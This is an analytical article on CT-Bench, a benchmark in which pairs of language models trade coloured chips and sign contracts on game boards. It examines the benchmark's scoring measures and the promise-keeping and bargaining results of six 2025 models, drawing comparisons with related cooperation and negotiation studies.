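Researchers have since given similar tools to language models. *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) offered agents commitment devices in Harvest, a game about gathering apples, and the agents used them to reach better results for the group. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models propose contracts for four simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The models voted on the proposals and could then accept or reject the winning contract before playing.

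The models in *CoopEval* averaged 7% without any such mechanism, 59% when they played the same partner repeatedly and 80% with contracts, on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. In theory, either repeated play or contracts can support full cooperation among rational players, so the gap between them reflects how well these models use each one. Tewolde and colleagues also point out two weaknesses in the theory of contracts: the version studied by Haupt and colleagues can divide the gains very unequally, and one-sided promises of payment are not enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. That is a reason to require both players' consent, as CT-Bench does.

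CT-Bench leaves more for the players to work out. Wyse and colleagues note that earlier agents often bargained over a single number in a fixed contract. A Prog-Trading player has to choose both the squares and the price.

### How much can P-Blue pay?

The five mechanisms also limit the price of P-Red's help in different ways. A direct swap is limited to ten blue chips, as in the previous section. In Pay-for-Partner and the two contracts over squares, P-Red's partner can pay only for squares that P-Red crosses.

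A six-move route has five coloured squares before the goal, so P-Blue could pay for at most five. On an asymmetric board, the limit is four, because if all five were blue, P-Blue could follow the same route without help and the board would not be asymmetric. A longer route doesn't raise the limit, since P-Red would still have to pay for at least one red square itself.

| Mechanism, used alone | Most that P-Blue can pay | P-Red's score | P-Blue's score |
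|---|---|---:|---:|
| Direct swap | 10 blue chips | 115 | 25 |
| Pay-for-Partner | 4 blue squares | 85 | 55 |
| Prog-Trading | 4 blue squares | 85 | 55 |
| NL-Trading | 4 blue squares | 85 | 55 |
| Prog-Points | 20 points | 85 | 55 |

P-Blue also has a spare green chip. In the deals over squares, P-Blue could use it for P-Red's step onto the goal, shifting another 5 points to P-Red. Even then, P-Red would gain only 20 of the 70 points that the deal adds.

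The players can therefore reach the Nash solution for this board, with scores of 105 and 35, through a direct swap but not through any other single mechanism. In Pay-for-Partner mode, they could reach it by combining a 20-point contract with promises to pay for four blue squares. But software would enforce only the 20 points, and once P-Blue had its red chip, it would have no selfish reason to pay for the squares.

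## What do the scores measure?

CT-Bench reports several measures for each game, and they can rank the same outcomes differently, so whether a deal counts as a success depends on which one is used. On the asymmetric board from the previous sections, one deal gives the highest possible total and perfect equality, but leaves P-Red no better off than if it had ignored its partner.

### Reward, joint reward and finishing

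A player's reward is its score at the end of the game:

reward = 20 + 5 × (chips left) if the player reaches the goal, otherwise 0

A player who finishes with 10 chips gets 70, before any transfer under a Prog-Points contract.

Reward measures how well an agent did for whoever it represents, and it is the goal given in the model's prompt, but it also depends on the partner. On mutually dependent boards in Pay-for-Partner mode, Wyse and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen model, Qwen-3-30B, averaged 5.8 points against a copy of itself. Playing as P-Red against GPT-4.1, it averaged 51.5, because GPT-4.1 kept most of its promises while Qwen-3-30B broke nearly all of its own.

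Joint reward adds the two players' rewards together. Normalised joint reward divides that sum by the highest possible one, which is always 140 in CT-Bench:

normalised joint reward = (P-Red's reward + P-Blue's reward) / 140

If P-Red finishes with 70 points and P-Blue is stuck, the result is 0.5.

Joint reward doesn't show how the players divided the points. It depends mainly on how many of them reach the goal.

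A separate measure, "both finished", is 1 if both players reach the goal and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of games in which both succeed. It overlaps heavily with the normalised joint reward. In Pay-for-Partner mode without contracts, both copies of GPT-4.1 finished in 43% of games. If exactly one copy had finished with 70 points in each of the remaining games, the normalised joint reward would have been 0.715, close to the actual 0.72.

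"Both finished" is the coarser measure, because a game in which one player finishes gets the same 0 as a game in which neither does. It also doesn't measure what a player gives up to finish, so P-Blue counts as having finished whether it ends with 70 points or 25.

### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality, best known from comparisons of national incomes. For two players it simplifies to:

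Gini = (higher reward − lower reward) / (2 × joint reward)

A Gini coefficient of 0 means equal scores. With two players, the maximum is 0.5, when one player has all the points. Scores of 105 and 35 give 0.25, which is the difference between the scores (70) divided by twice their total (280).

A low Gini isn't always a good result, since two players with 30 points each are as equal as two players with 70 each. If both players score 0, the Gini is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Wyse and colleagues appear to give such games a Gini of 0, so a game in which both players fail completely counts as perfectly equal.

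### Beating the baseline

A player's baseline reward is the most it could score if the players couldn't interact. This is the outside option described earlier, which is always 70 or 0. "Both beat baseline" is 1 if each player scores more than its baseline, and 0 otherwise.

This measure most closely matches the models' instructions to cooperate only for a strict benefit. On the example board, a one-for-one swap fails the test, while an exchange for two blue chips passes.

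Wyse and colleagues report the measure only for asymmetric boards. Independent boards have no surplus, so the players can't both do better. On mutually dependent boards, both baselines are 0, and the measure adds little beyond whether both players finished.

The measure is only yes or no, so a deal that gives P-Red 5 extra points counts the same as one that gives it 35. In Pay-for-Partner mode, the measure also tests route planning, because without a contract P-Red can score above 70 only by leaving its red trail.

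No model achieved this on any asymmetric board without a contract. The models therefore missed profitable deals, but the result doesn't show whether they bargained badly or never noticed the other routes.

### Defection rate

The defection rate applies only to Pay-for-Partner promises:

defection rate = promised payments not made / promised payments that came due

Suppose P-Blue promises to pay for four of P-Red's moves. P-Red asks for three of the payments and P-Blue makes two, so the rate of broken promises is one third. The fourth promise doesn't count because P-Red never asked for the payment.

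The rate combines players who refuse to hand over what they promised with players who have run out of the right colour. It also gives every broken promise the same weight, although the partner may lose 5 points from one and 70 from another on the last step.

A low defection rate can mean that a model is reliable or that it rarely makes promises. The rate is also very uncertain when promises are scarce. With Prog-Trading contracts, which reduce the need for promises, Qwen-3-235B had a defection rate of 0.49 with a margin of error of 0.57, so the range covers everything from 0 to 1.

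### What a pair scores without trading

Wyse and colleagues don't report a score for two players who ignore each other, but it follows from their rules. The arithmetic in this table is not theirs, and it assumes that a player who can finish alone does so in six moves.

| Board type | Number of boards | Normalised joint reward | Both finished | Gini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
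| Mutually dependent | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| Asymmetric | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Average over all boards** | **80** | **0.50** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

The average joint reward, for example, is (20 × 1 + 20 × 0 + 40 × 0.5) / 80 = 0.5.

In Pay-for-Partner mode without contracts, Qwen-3-30B had a normalised joint reward of 0.52, a both-finished rate of 0.26 and a Gini of 0.26. All three are within the margin of error of the no-trade scores. Wyse and colleagues seem to include games in which both players score 0 when they calculate the Gini, because the no-trade pair would have a Gini of 0.33 without those games.

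A pair can score 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1 without cooperating, so only the remaining 0.5 reflects the benefit of cooperation. Qwen-3-30B scored 0.52, which is 0.02 above that baseline, or about 4% of the available surplus. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72, or 44% of the surplus.

Qwen-3-30B's two copies made promises to each other but broke 94% of those that came due. This left them about where they would have been without any agreement, so their scores don't mean that they ignored each other.

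Failed cooperation can also leave a pair below the no-trade score. In the earlier example, where P-Blue pays for two squares and then stops, P-Red is stranded with 0 and P-Blue finishes with 65. Their normalised joint reward is 0.46, below the 0.5 they would have scored without trading.

### Why the average over all boards misleads

Both players can finish without help on a quarter of the boards, and only one can on half of them. The average score therefore mixes results from boards that require cooperation with results from boards that don't.

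On mutually dependent boards, GPT-4.1 averaged 60.9 of a possible 70 points per player against a copy of itself, or 0.87 of the maximum. Qwen-3-30B averaged 5.8 points, or 0.08 of the maximum. If both models scored the maximum on the independent boards, their overall averages imply that both scored about 0.5 on the asymmetric boards, the same as a pair that never trades.

The gap between 0.72 and 0.52 therefore seems to come almost entirely from 20 of the 80 boards. GPT-4.1 cooperated well when both copies needed help and hardly at all when only one did, but its overall average doesn't show this difference.

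The no-trade score also depends on the choice of boards. Without the 20 independent boards, it would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, and no pair could finish together without a deal. Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times on every board and found that its normalised joint reward varied more between boards (standard deviation 0.209) than between repeated games on the same board (0.094).

Price negotiations have a similar problem, because an overall average can hide differences between cheap and expensive items. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) therefore divides the goods into five price groups and calculates every measure separately for each group.

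### Where equality, total and individual gain conflict

The example board shows how far the measures can diverge. The first four rows of this table use ordinary swaps. In the last row, P-Red pays a red chip in Pay-for-Partner mode and P-Blue then breaks all its promises.

| Outcome | P-Red | P-Blue | Normalised joint reward | Gini | Both beat baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| No deal | 70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
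| One blue chip for one red | 70 | 70 | 1.00 | 0 | No |
| Two blue chips for one red | 75 | 65 | 1.00 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Eight blue chips for one red | 105 | 35 | 1.00 | 0.25 | Yes |
| P-Blue breaks its promises | 65 | 75 | 1.00 | 0.04 | No |

Joint reward is the same in the last four rows, so it doesn't show who bargained well or whether one player cheated the other. The Gini coefficient is lowest for the one-for-one swap, from which P-Red gains nothing, and higher for the price of eight chips, which divides the surplus equally.

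This is because CT-Bench calculates the Gini from final scores rather than gains. In the one-for-one swap, P-Red gains 0 points and P-Blue gains 70, so a Gini based on gains would be 0.5. If P-Blue gives eight chips instead, each player gains 35 and the Gini would be 0.

On an asymmetric board, a Gini of 0, meaning equal final scores, is better evidence of generosity, or of a mistake, than of bargaining skill, because an equal score gives a selfish P-Red no reason to help. Someone could still reasonably prefer equal scores, since P-Red didn't earn its advantage, which comes entirely from the layout of the board.

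The conflict affects real results. In Pay-for-Partner mode without contracts, Meta's LLaMA Maverick had the highest normalised joint reward of the six models, 0.97, and the lowest Gini, 0.05. Its two copies both finished on 95% of all boards, so they must have both finished on at least 36 of the 40 asymmetric ones. Yet they never both beat their baselines on those 40. P-Blue beats its baseline just by finishing, so P-Red must have helped without making a profit whenever both finished. The model that scored best on teamwork therefore didn't follow the instruction to be selfish.

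Wyse and colleagues check for this in the ordinary trading mode by counting "bad trades". A trade is bad if a player who could finish alone gains nothing or loses from it. The one-for-one swap on the example board is a bad trade for P-Red, even though it doubles the joint reward. Maverick and Meta's other model, LLaMA Scout, made far more bad trades than the other models.

### Measures used in other tests

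Many negotiation tests count how often the players reach a deal. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), for instance, reports acceptance rates, each side's payoff and the length of the talks. A high acceptance rate is a good sign only if a deal is worth making. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on business-school negotiation exercises, first tested models on a case in which no deal could benefit both sides. Only models that reliably walked away qualified for the main tests.

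Other measures compare the result with the best possible one. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) divides joint reward by the optimum, as CT-Bench does, but adds two comparisons. In one, agents solve the problem alone with full information, which shows whether they can work out the answer. In the other, they can't communicate, which shows how much communication helps.

Zhu and colleagues subtract each side's outside option before they calculate anything else:

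efficiency = surplus achieved / largest possible surplus

share = one side's gain over its outside option / surplus achieved

If the players on the example board made no deal, efficiency would be 0 rather than 0.5. The one-for-one swap and the eight-chip deal would both have an efficiency of 1, but P-Red's share would be 0% in the first and 50% in the second. Efficiency and share thus separate finding a good deal from winning a good part of it. CT-Bench's joint reward and Gini don't make this distinction.

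Cosentino and colleagues measure how far a deal is from the Nash bargaining solution and from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal, meaning one that can't be improved for either side without making the other worse off. Every price from one to ten blue chips on the example board is Pareto-efficient, so only the distance from the Nash solution would distinguish between them. Using that distance would mean accepting the Nash price of eight chips as the right target, although the turn-taking model predicts one or two.

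An agent that does well for itself may do less well for the pair. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, people divided books, hats and balls with five trained agents. The agent that earned the most for itself, 6.50 points per game, ranked third by the average earnings of both sides. The agent that ranked first on that measure earned 5.98 for itself.

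Win rates suit games that only one player can win. They would be misleading in CT-Bench, where P-Red would "win" 70–0 on an asymmetric board by refusing every deal, including profitable ones.

Ratings combine results against many opponents into one number. Zhu and colleagues base theirs on the share of the surplus that each model gets, and adjust for who speaks first and which role is easier. Unlike Elo scores, which are used in chess, their ratings don't depend on the order in which the games are processed. Their ratings also reflect the size of each win, which ratings based only on wins and losses leave out.

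Even a good rating applies only to the opponents in the test. Tewolde and colleagues report average payoffs against all the models they tested, and payoffs after simulated evolution in which more successful models become more common. A model that profits from generous partners may do worse once those partners become rare.

CT-Bench's main results come from games in which each model plays a copy of itself, so they can't show which model is the strongest bargainer. If one copy gets an excellent deal, the other has accepted a poor one. Zhu and colleagues use self-play to measure how much value a pair creates, and games between different models to rank bargaining strength.

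Process measures record how players reached a result, such as how often they made counteroffers or kept their promises. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and GPT-4o agents gained similar amounts in a chip-trading game, but the agents more often offered many chips in return for few. Cosentino and colleagues compare each offer with what the agent concluded in its reasoning that its partner wants, since the outcome alone can't show whether the agent used that knowledge strategically or gave way.

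Agents can also become more successful but less reliable. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents prompted to use deception in a game of conquest won more often but kept fewer agreements. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* handles this by scoring a contract separately from whether the agents keep it. It values the contract by what each side could expect if each complied for as long as the other did.

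Process measures can also be misread. Yadav and colleagues tracked how often agents submitted a task once they had all the information for it. In ordinary play, o3 submitted only 45% of such tasks. The experiment described earlier, in which software answered o3's requests, showed that it was able to submit them, so the low rate isn't good evidence that it had trouble carrying out the work.

### Choosing a measure

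For CT-Bench, the type of board matters as much as the formula. The best measure for each question is:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Can the model follow the rules and reach the goal? | Both finished, on independent boards |
| Can two copies find a deal when both need one? | Normalised joint reward, on mutually dependent boards |
| Does the weaker player get the help it needs? | P-Blue's reward, on asymmetric boards |
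| Do both players profit from the deal? | Both beat baseline, on asymmetric boards |
| Who got the better price? | Each player's share of the surplus |
| Does the model keep its promises? | Defection rate, alongside the number of promises that came due |
| Which of two models bargains better? | Share of the surplus when they play each other in both roles |
| Why did cooperation fail? | Process measures, combined with experiments that automate one side |

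## How well do language models do, with and without contracts?

Wyse and colleagues ran CT-Bench on six models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Meta's LLaMA Maverick and LLaMA Scout, and Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B. Each model played a copy of itself on all 80 boards, without a contract and with each of the three contract types. The models played in both Pay-for-Partner mode, where players promise to pay for each other's later moves, and the ordinary mode, where players swap chips on the spot. Most results come from one game per board, but GPT-4.1 played every board five times in Pay-for-Partner mode.

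All six models date from 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. LLaMA Scout scores about 131, GPT-4.1 138 and Haiku 4.5 143. OpenAI's o1 had reached 143 by December 2024, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. By November 2026, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. No published CT-Bench results appear to cover models newer than the original six.

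### Without a contract

In Pay-for-Partner mode without contracts, normalised joint reward averaged 0.77, and both players finished in 60% of games. A pair that never trades would score 0.5, so the models achieved a little over half of the available surplus.

The table compares these results with those for ordinary swaps. "Both profit" is the share of asymmetric boards on which both players beat their baselines, and the last column is the defection rate in Pay-for-Partner mode.

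| Model | Joint reward, promises | Joint reward, swaps | Both profit, promises | Both profit, swaps | Promises broken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA Maverick | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA Scout | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
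| **Average** | **0.77** | **0.81** | **0** | **0.20** | **0.32** |

General capability doesn't explain this ranking. LLaMA Maverick came first in both modes, although Epoch AI rates it below GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-235B and Haiku 4.5. Part of its lead in Pay-for-Partner mode came from P-Reds that helped their partners for no profit, against their instructions.

Haiku 4.5 did the same on a smaller scale. Its two copies averaged the full 70 points each on mutually dependent boards. Both finished in 82% of all games, so they must both have finished on at least 26 of the 40 asymmetric boards. P-Red made no profit on any of them.

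### Why swaps are more profitable than promises

In about 400 Pay-for-Partner games on asymmetric boards, no deal left both players better off than they would have been alone. With ordinary swaps, both players were better off than alone in 20% of games.

To gain from swaps, P-Red can stay on its red trail and only has to ask for at least two blue chips for each red one. To gain in Pay-for-Partner mode, it has to leave the route that the prompt gives as its best, find another that crosses blue squares, and trust P-Blue to pay along the way.

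With the same boards and the same selfish instructions, two copies of Qwen-3-235B both profited on 40% of asymmetric boards when they could swap chips, and on none when they had to rely on promises. The model could clearly negotiate a good trade for a red chip, so its failure in Pay-for-Partner mode probably has more to do with planning or trust than with bargaining. For GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B, the rate was only 7% even with swaps, or about three boards in 40, so removing the need to rely on promises was not enough for them.

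The two modes differ much less in total score. The average joint reward was 0.77 with promises and 0.81 with swaps, and the margins of error overlap. But this small difference combines large gains for some models with large losses for others. The Qwen models, which broke many of their promises, gained 0.18 and 0.22 with swaps, which nobody can break.

Haiku 4.5, which kept nearly all of its promises, lost 0.15. With swaps, both of its copies finished in only 53% of games, barely more than the 50% of boards that are independent or mutually dependent. Its P-Red therefore seems to have usually refused to trade away a red chip, although the same model had often given one away under a promise. One possible reason is that "I'll pay for one of your moves if you pay for one of mine" sounds like an even exchange even when P-Red has no use for its half, while a proposed swap makes clear what P-Red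 would give up. Wyse and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Which contracts raise the score

The next table gives the normalised joint reward for each model and contract type in Pay-for-Partner mode.

| Model | No contract | Prog-Points | NL-Trading | Prog-Trading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA Maverick | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA Scout | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
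| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| **Average** | **0.77** | **0.78** | **0.75** | **0.89** |

Only Prog-Trading, in which software carries out a list of agreed squares, raised the average much. It increased the models' share of the available surplus, measured from the 0.5 that a pair gets without trading, from 54% to 78%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001).

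The gain was also fairly consistent from board to board. On 45 of the 60 boards where at least one player needs help, Prog-Trading had the highest or joint highest rate of both players finishing, compared with 6 for playing without a contract.

The gain was much less consistent from model to model. GPT-4.1 gained 0.16, Qwen-3-235B 0.24 and Qwen-3-30B 0.30. The changes for the other three models were 0.02 or less and cancelled out, so GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models account for all of the average gain. They also did worst without contracts.

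LLaMA Maverick and Haiku 4.5 had little room to improve. LLaMA Scout had more, but although its copies signed a Prog-Trading contract in 91% of games, both finished in only 69%, compared with 71% without a contract. Six models are too few to show which kinds of model contracts help in general, even if the p-value is small.

### Two ways of benefiting from Prog-Trading

Wyse and colleagues publish separate scores on mutually dependent boards for three of the models. The asymmetric columns below are estimates, calculated from the overall averages as in the previous section.

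| Model | Mutually dependent, no contract | Mutually dependent, Prog-Trading | Asymmetric, no contract | Asymmetric, Prog-Trading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Qwen-3-30B improved most on mutually dependent boards, where each copy averaged 5.8 points without a contract and 50 with one. Under a contract, software transferred the chips, so the copies could not break their promises on the squares the contract covered.

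Nearly all of GPT-4.1's improvement came from asymmetric boards, where P-Red had almost never helped before. The contract seems to have led it to agree to something it otherwise ignored, perhaps because the players negotiate before anyone moves.

There is little sign in either case that contracts made models more trustworthy. Qwen-3-30B still broke 94% of the promises it made outside its contract, and the average defection rate across models fell only from 0.32 to 0.29. Players made fewer promises, and the software handled some of the exchanges that promises had covered. Wyse and colleagues counted 38% fewer Pay-for-Partner arrangements under Prog-Trading than without a contract.

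### Why promising points did so little

Players signed Prog-Points contracts most often, in 92% of Pay-for-Partner games, compared with 80% for Prog-Trading. But the joint reward rose by only 0.01, and the share of games in which both players finished rose only from 60% to 62%. These changes are well within the margin of error.

A points contract gives a player a reason to help, but the players still have to arrange the help, which GPT-4.1 did not always manage to do. Copies of GPT-4.1 signed a Prog-Points contract in every game, but their joint reward rose only from 0.72 to 0.73, and they never both profited on an asymmetric board. In the ordinary trading mode, where one swap would have been enough, they again signed every time, but both finished in 54% of games, the same share as without a contract.

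Some of the other models used the contracts to make P-Red's help profitable. In Pay-for-Partner mode, both players profited on 10% of asymmetric boards, up from 0%, with LLaMA Maverick reaching 20% and Qwen-3-235B 17%. This fits the contract's design, which lets P-Red collect points without leaving its red trail. In Prog-Trading, which requires a new route, both players profited on only 6% of those boards.

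Prog-Points should also help at bottlenecks. Players who controlled the last squares before the goal broke 30% of their promises there without a contract and 21% with Prog-Points. The drop is modest, and Wyse and colleagues report no significance test for it. It may be modest partly because many contracts promised points to only one player. If that player was not the one in control, the contract did nothing to prevent a refusal.

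### Contracts matter less when players can swap

Contracts can add less in ordinary swaps, which already remove the risk of a broken promise. In that mode, Prog-Trading raised the average joint reward from 0.81 to 0.84 and the share of games in which both players finished from 65% to 71%. The margins of error overlap for both figures, so these gains are only suggestive. On mutually dependent boards, the pairs already averaged 0.93 without a contract, compared with 0.95 under Prog-Points.

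Haiku 4.5 gained the most from Prog-Points here, rising from 0.76 to 0.82, while both Qwen models fell by 0.04. With one game per board, each model's margin of error is about 0.06, which is too large to draw conclusions from differences this small.

NL-Trading clearly hurt performance in this mode. The average fell from 0.81 to 0.73, and the share of asymmetric boards on which both players profited fell from 20% to 13%.

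### Why contracts in ordinary language backfired

On mutually dependent boards in Pay-for-Partner mode, both players finished in 61% of games with no contract, 79% with Prog-Trading, and 46% with NL-Trading, where the conversation is the contract.

Contracts covered about the same number of squares under Prog-Trading and NL-Trading, an average of about 2.6 per game on these boards. Each player needs two chips from the other, so a pair needs four squares covered. Contracts of either kind usually covered fewer than four, and the players had to arrange the rest during the game to finish.

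They did this much less often after an ordinary-language negotiation:

| Pay-for-Partner mode, mutually dependent boards | Prog-Trading | NL-Trading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Squares covered by contract, per game | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Further arrangements proposed, per game | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Further arrangements accepted, per game | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Refusals to trade that cited the contract | 74% | 94% |
| Games in which both players finished | 79% | 46% |

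Wyse and colleagues conclude that players rely too heavily on a contract in ordinary language and so see no need for further trades. The last two lines support this conclusion, but a model's stated reason for a decision may not be its real one, and players also cited their contracts often under Prog-Trading. Better evidence comes from the ordinary trading mode, where the same pattern appears. Players made 1.95 trades per game under NL-Trading and 3.28 under Prog-Trading, and they cited the contract in 86% of refusals under NL-Trading and 60% under Prog-Trading. The joint reward on mutually dependent boards was 0.64 with an NL-Trading contract and 0.93 with no contract.

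The difference may arise because players in Prog-Trading confirm a list of squares, which they can check against their routes for gaps. Players in NL-Trading have only a long conversation in which both sides sounded satisfied. Giving them the same list, while keeping the conversation as the binding text, would test whether this is the cause.

In Pay-for-Partner mode, NL-Trading affected the models very differently. The overall average joint reward fell only from 0.77 to 0.75, but LLaMA Maverick lost 0.20 and Haiku 4.5 lost 0.12, while Qwen-3-235B gained 0.15 and Qwen-3-30B gained 0.08. On mutually dependent boards, Haiku's average score per player dropped from 70 to 39.1 and Qwen-3-30B's rose from 5.8 to 42.5. An incomplete contract with enforcement greatly helped copies that constantly broke their word, but it mainly discouraged copies that would have kept their word from making promises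 that would have worked.

### Prog-Trading helps the weaker player

On asymmetric boards, P-Blue's average reward was 68% higher with Prog-Trading than without a contract (p < 0.001). P-Red's reward did not change significantly.

Both players finished in 79% of all Prog-Trading games, an average of 63 boards out of 80. Even if these included every independent and mutually dependent board, both players must also have finished on at least 23 asymmetric boards on average. Both profited on only two or three asymmetric boards. P-Red was told to cooperate only for a strict benefit, so in most of these games it either signed a contract it should have refused under its instructions or failed to use the contract it had.

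Many of the contracts were evenly balanced. On asymmetric boards, 49% of Prog-Trading contracts gave each player the same number of squares. The example board used earlier shows why such a contract is worth nothing to P-Red:

```
         col 0   1   2   3
row 0        G   R   R   R
row 1        R   B   R   R
row 2        B   B   B   R
row 3        B   B   B   G
```

Suppose P-Red supplies the chip for P-Blue's step onto (1,0), and P-Blue supplies the chip for P-Red's step onto (1,1). If P-Red keeps to its red trail along the top and down the side, it never uses P-Blue's chip and finishes with 65 points, instead of the 70 it would have scored alone. If it goes through (0,1), (1,1), (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3) instead, it crosses the blue square and saves one red chip, which brings its score back to 70.

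To profit, P-Red has to ask for two blue squares, such as (1,1) and (2,2), in return for one red square, and then take a route that crosses both. It would finish with 75 points. The contract looks unfair, but P-Blue would still go from 0 to 65 points. A model that judges the deal by counting the squares on each side will miss P-Blue's gain.

### What terms the players reached

Players agreed on a contract in 86% of games on average. Haiku 4.5 agreed in 67%, significantly less often than the other models (p < 0.001). In ordinary trading mode, it rejected or failed to reach a Prog-Trading contract in 41% of games.

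Points contracts were far more unequal than contracts over squares. On 39% of asymmetric boards, the contract gave points to only one player when the other finished. For the two Qwen models the figure was 74%, again a significant difference (p < 0.001). Unequal terms make sense on these boards because P-Red would reach the goal anyway, so P-Blue has no reason to reward it for finishing, whereas P-Red needs a reason to help.

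The first offer also appears to matter. In Prog-Points, P-Red, which opens every negotiation, secured about 60% of the points even on independent and mutually dependent boards, where it has no general advantage. All six models showed this tendency. In Prog-Trading, the shares were close to equal even on asymmetric boards. Wyse and colleagues did not test the effect of opening directly, since P-Blue never opened a self-play negotiation.

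On an independent board, a 60–40 split is a mistake by P-Blue, because the contract only moves points from one player to the other.

### Bargaining tactics

Wyse and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, sort the negotiation messages by tactic, using ten categories. Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74% of its contract negotiations, compared with 39% for the other models. The LLaMA models argued that their partner needed them more in 17.5% of theirs, compared with 54% for the others. Both differences are significant (p < 0.001), although they depend on GPT-5-mini having sorted the messages correctly.

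The LLaMA result fits the way those models played, since a P-Red that doesn't mention its stronger position is less likely to benefit from it. But the same models signed contracts readily, and in the ordinary trading mode with Prog-Points they were among the better models at earning a profit for both sides. Both players profited on 45% of asymmetric boards with Maverick and 47% with Scout, so a player evidently doesn't need to point out its partner's weakness to make a profitable deal.

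Haiku's negotiations were often long and sometimes heated. In one Prog-Points game on an asymmetric board, a copy of Haiku first asked for 18 points, then proposed terms of 8 and 15, then 9 and 14, and settled at 10 and 13. In another game, on a mutually dependent board, a copy told its partner that an earlier claim was "intellectually dishonest". On an independent board, a copy threatened to go on alone and leave its partner with 0 points, but the threat was empty because the partner didn't need any help.

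For Prog-Points contracts, Wyse and colleagues measured the net points players secured with each tactic, which are the points a player was promised minus the points it promised to others. P-Reds that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer on an asymmetric board had an average net gain of 7.4 points. Players that pressed their partner with a deadline had a net gain of 1.3 points on mutually dependent boards but usually had a net loss on asymmetric ones.

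These averages don't show that the tactics caused the results. P-Red has good reason to issue an ultimatum on an asymmetric board because it can do without a deal, and that advantage would help it whatever it said. Players may likewise resort to deadline pressure when their position is poor. To measure a tactic's effect, researchers would have to tell some players to use it and tell others in the same positions not to.

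### Hiding the other player's position

In one experiment, Wyse and colleagues hid each player's location, goal, chips and best route from the other while two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated contracts.

On asymmetric boards, P-Red gained 12.9 net points when the players could see each other's state and 5.1 when they couldn't, a significant difference (p < 0.001). Wyse and colleagues explain that full information lets P-Red see how much P-Blue depends on it and set its terms accordingly. Cosentino and colleagues' agents, by contrast, did not reliably get better terms from knowing a partner's preferences. Agents may find it easier to exploit a partner that is stuck than to exploit a ranking of what the partner wants.

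But the experiment hid both players' states at once, so it can't separate two explanations. P-Red may have asked for more because it knew P-Blue was stuck, or P-Blue may have conceded more because it knew P-Red could leave. Hiding one player's state at a time would distinguish between them, and the published code allows this.

The other results of the experiment are weaker:

| GPT-4.1 | State visible | State hidden | Statistically significant? |
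|---|---:|---:|---|
| P-Red's net points, asymmetric boards | 12.9 | 5.1 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| P-Red's net squares, asymmetric boards | 0.45 | 0.2 | No (p ≈ 0.15) |
| Equal split of points, mutually dependent boards | 70% | 75% | No |
| Equal split of squares, mutually dependent boards | 70% | 95% | No |

The last three rows all suggest that players bargain harder when they can see each other's position. There are only 20 mutually dependent boards, so the drop from 95% to 70% would amount to five contracts if each board counted once.

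Even the visible-state figure of 0.45 net squares is a small gain for P-Red. Each extra square is worth 5 points if P-Red's route uses it, so the average contract offered a gain of just over 2 points.

P-Red collects the 12.9 net points only when P-Blue finishes, and in the main Pay-for-Partner games with Prog-Points, GPT-4.1's P-Blue almost never finished on an asymmetric board. If P-Blue needed one red chip, P-Red could have spent 5 points to collect about 13. GPT-4.1 bargained well enough to get those terms, but its two copies did not then arrange for the chip that P-Blue needed to finish.

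### What newer models might do

The closest evidence for newer models comes from *CoopEval*, in which Tewolde and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash alongside older models. Contracts raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.80, where 1 is the score when everyone cooperates. They worked far better than Prog-Points did in CT-Bench.

Much of that contrast comes from how much the models cooperated without contracts. The newer models in *CoopEval* defected nearly every time, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions in three of the four games. The CT-Bench models scored 0.77 without contracts, partly because several helped for no profit. If newer models follow selfish instructions more strictly, they may score lower than LLaMA Maverick or Haiku 4.5 without a contract and have more to gain from one.

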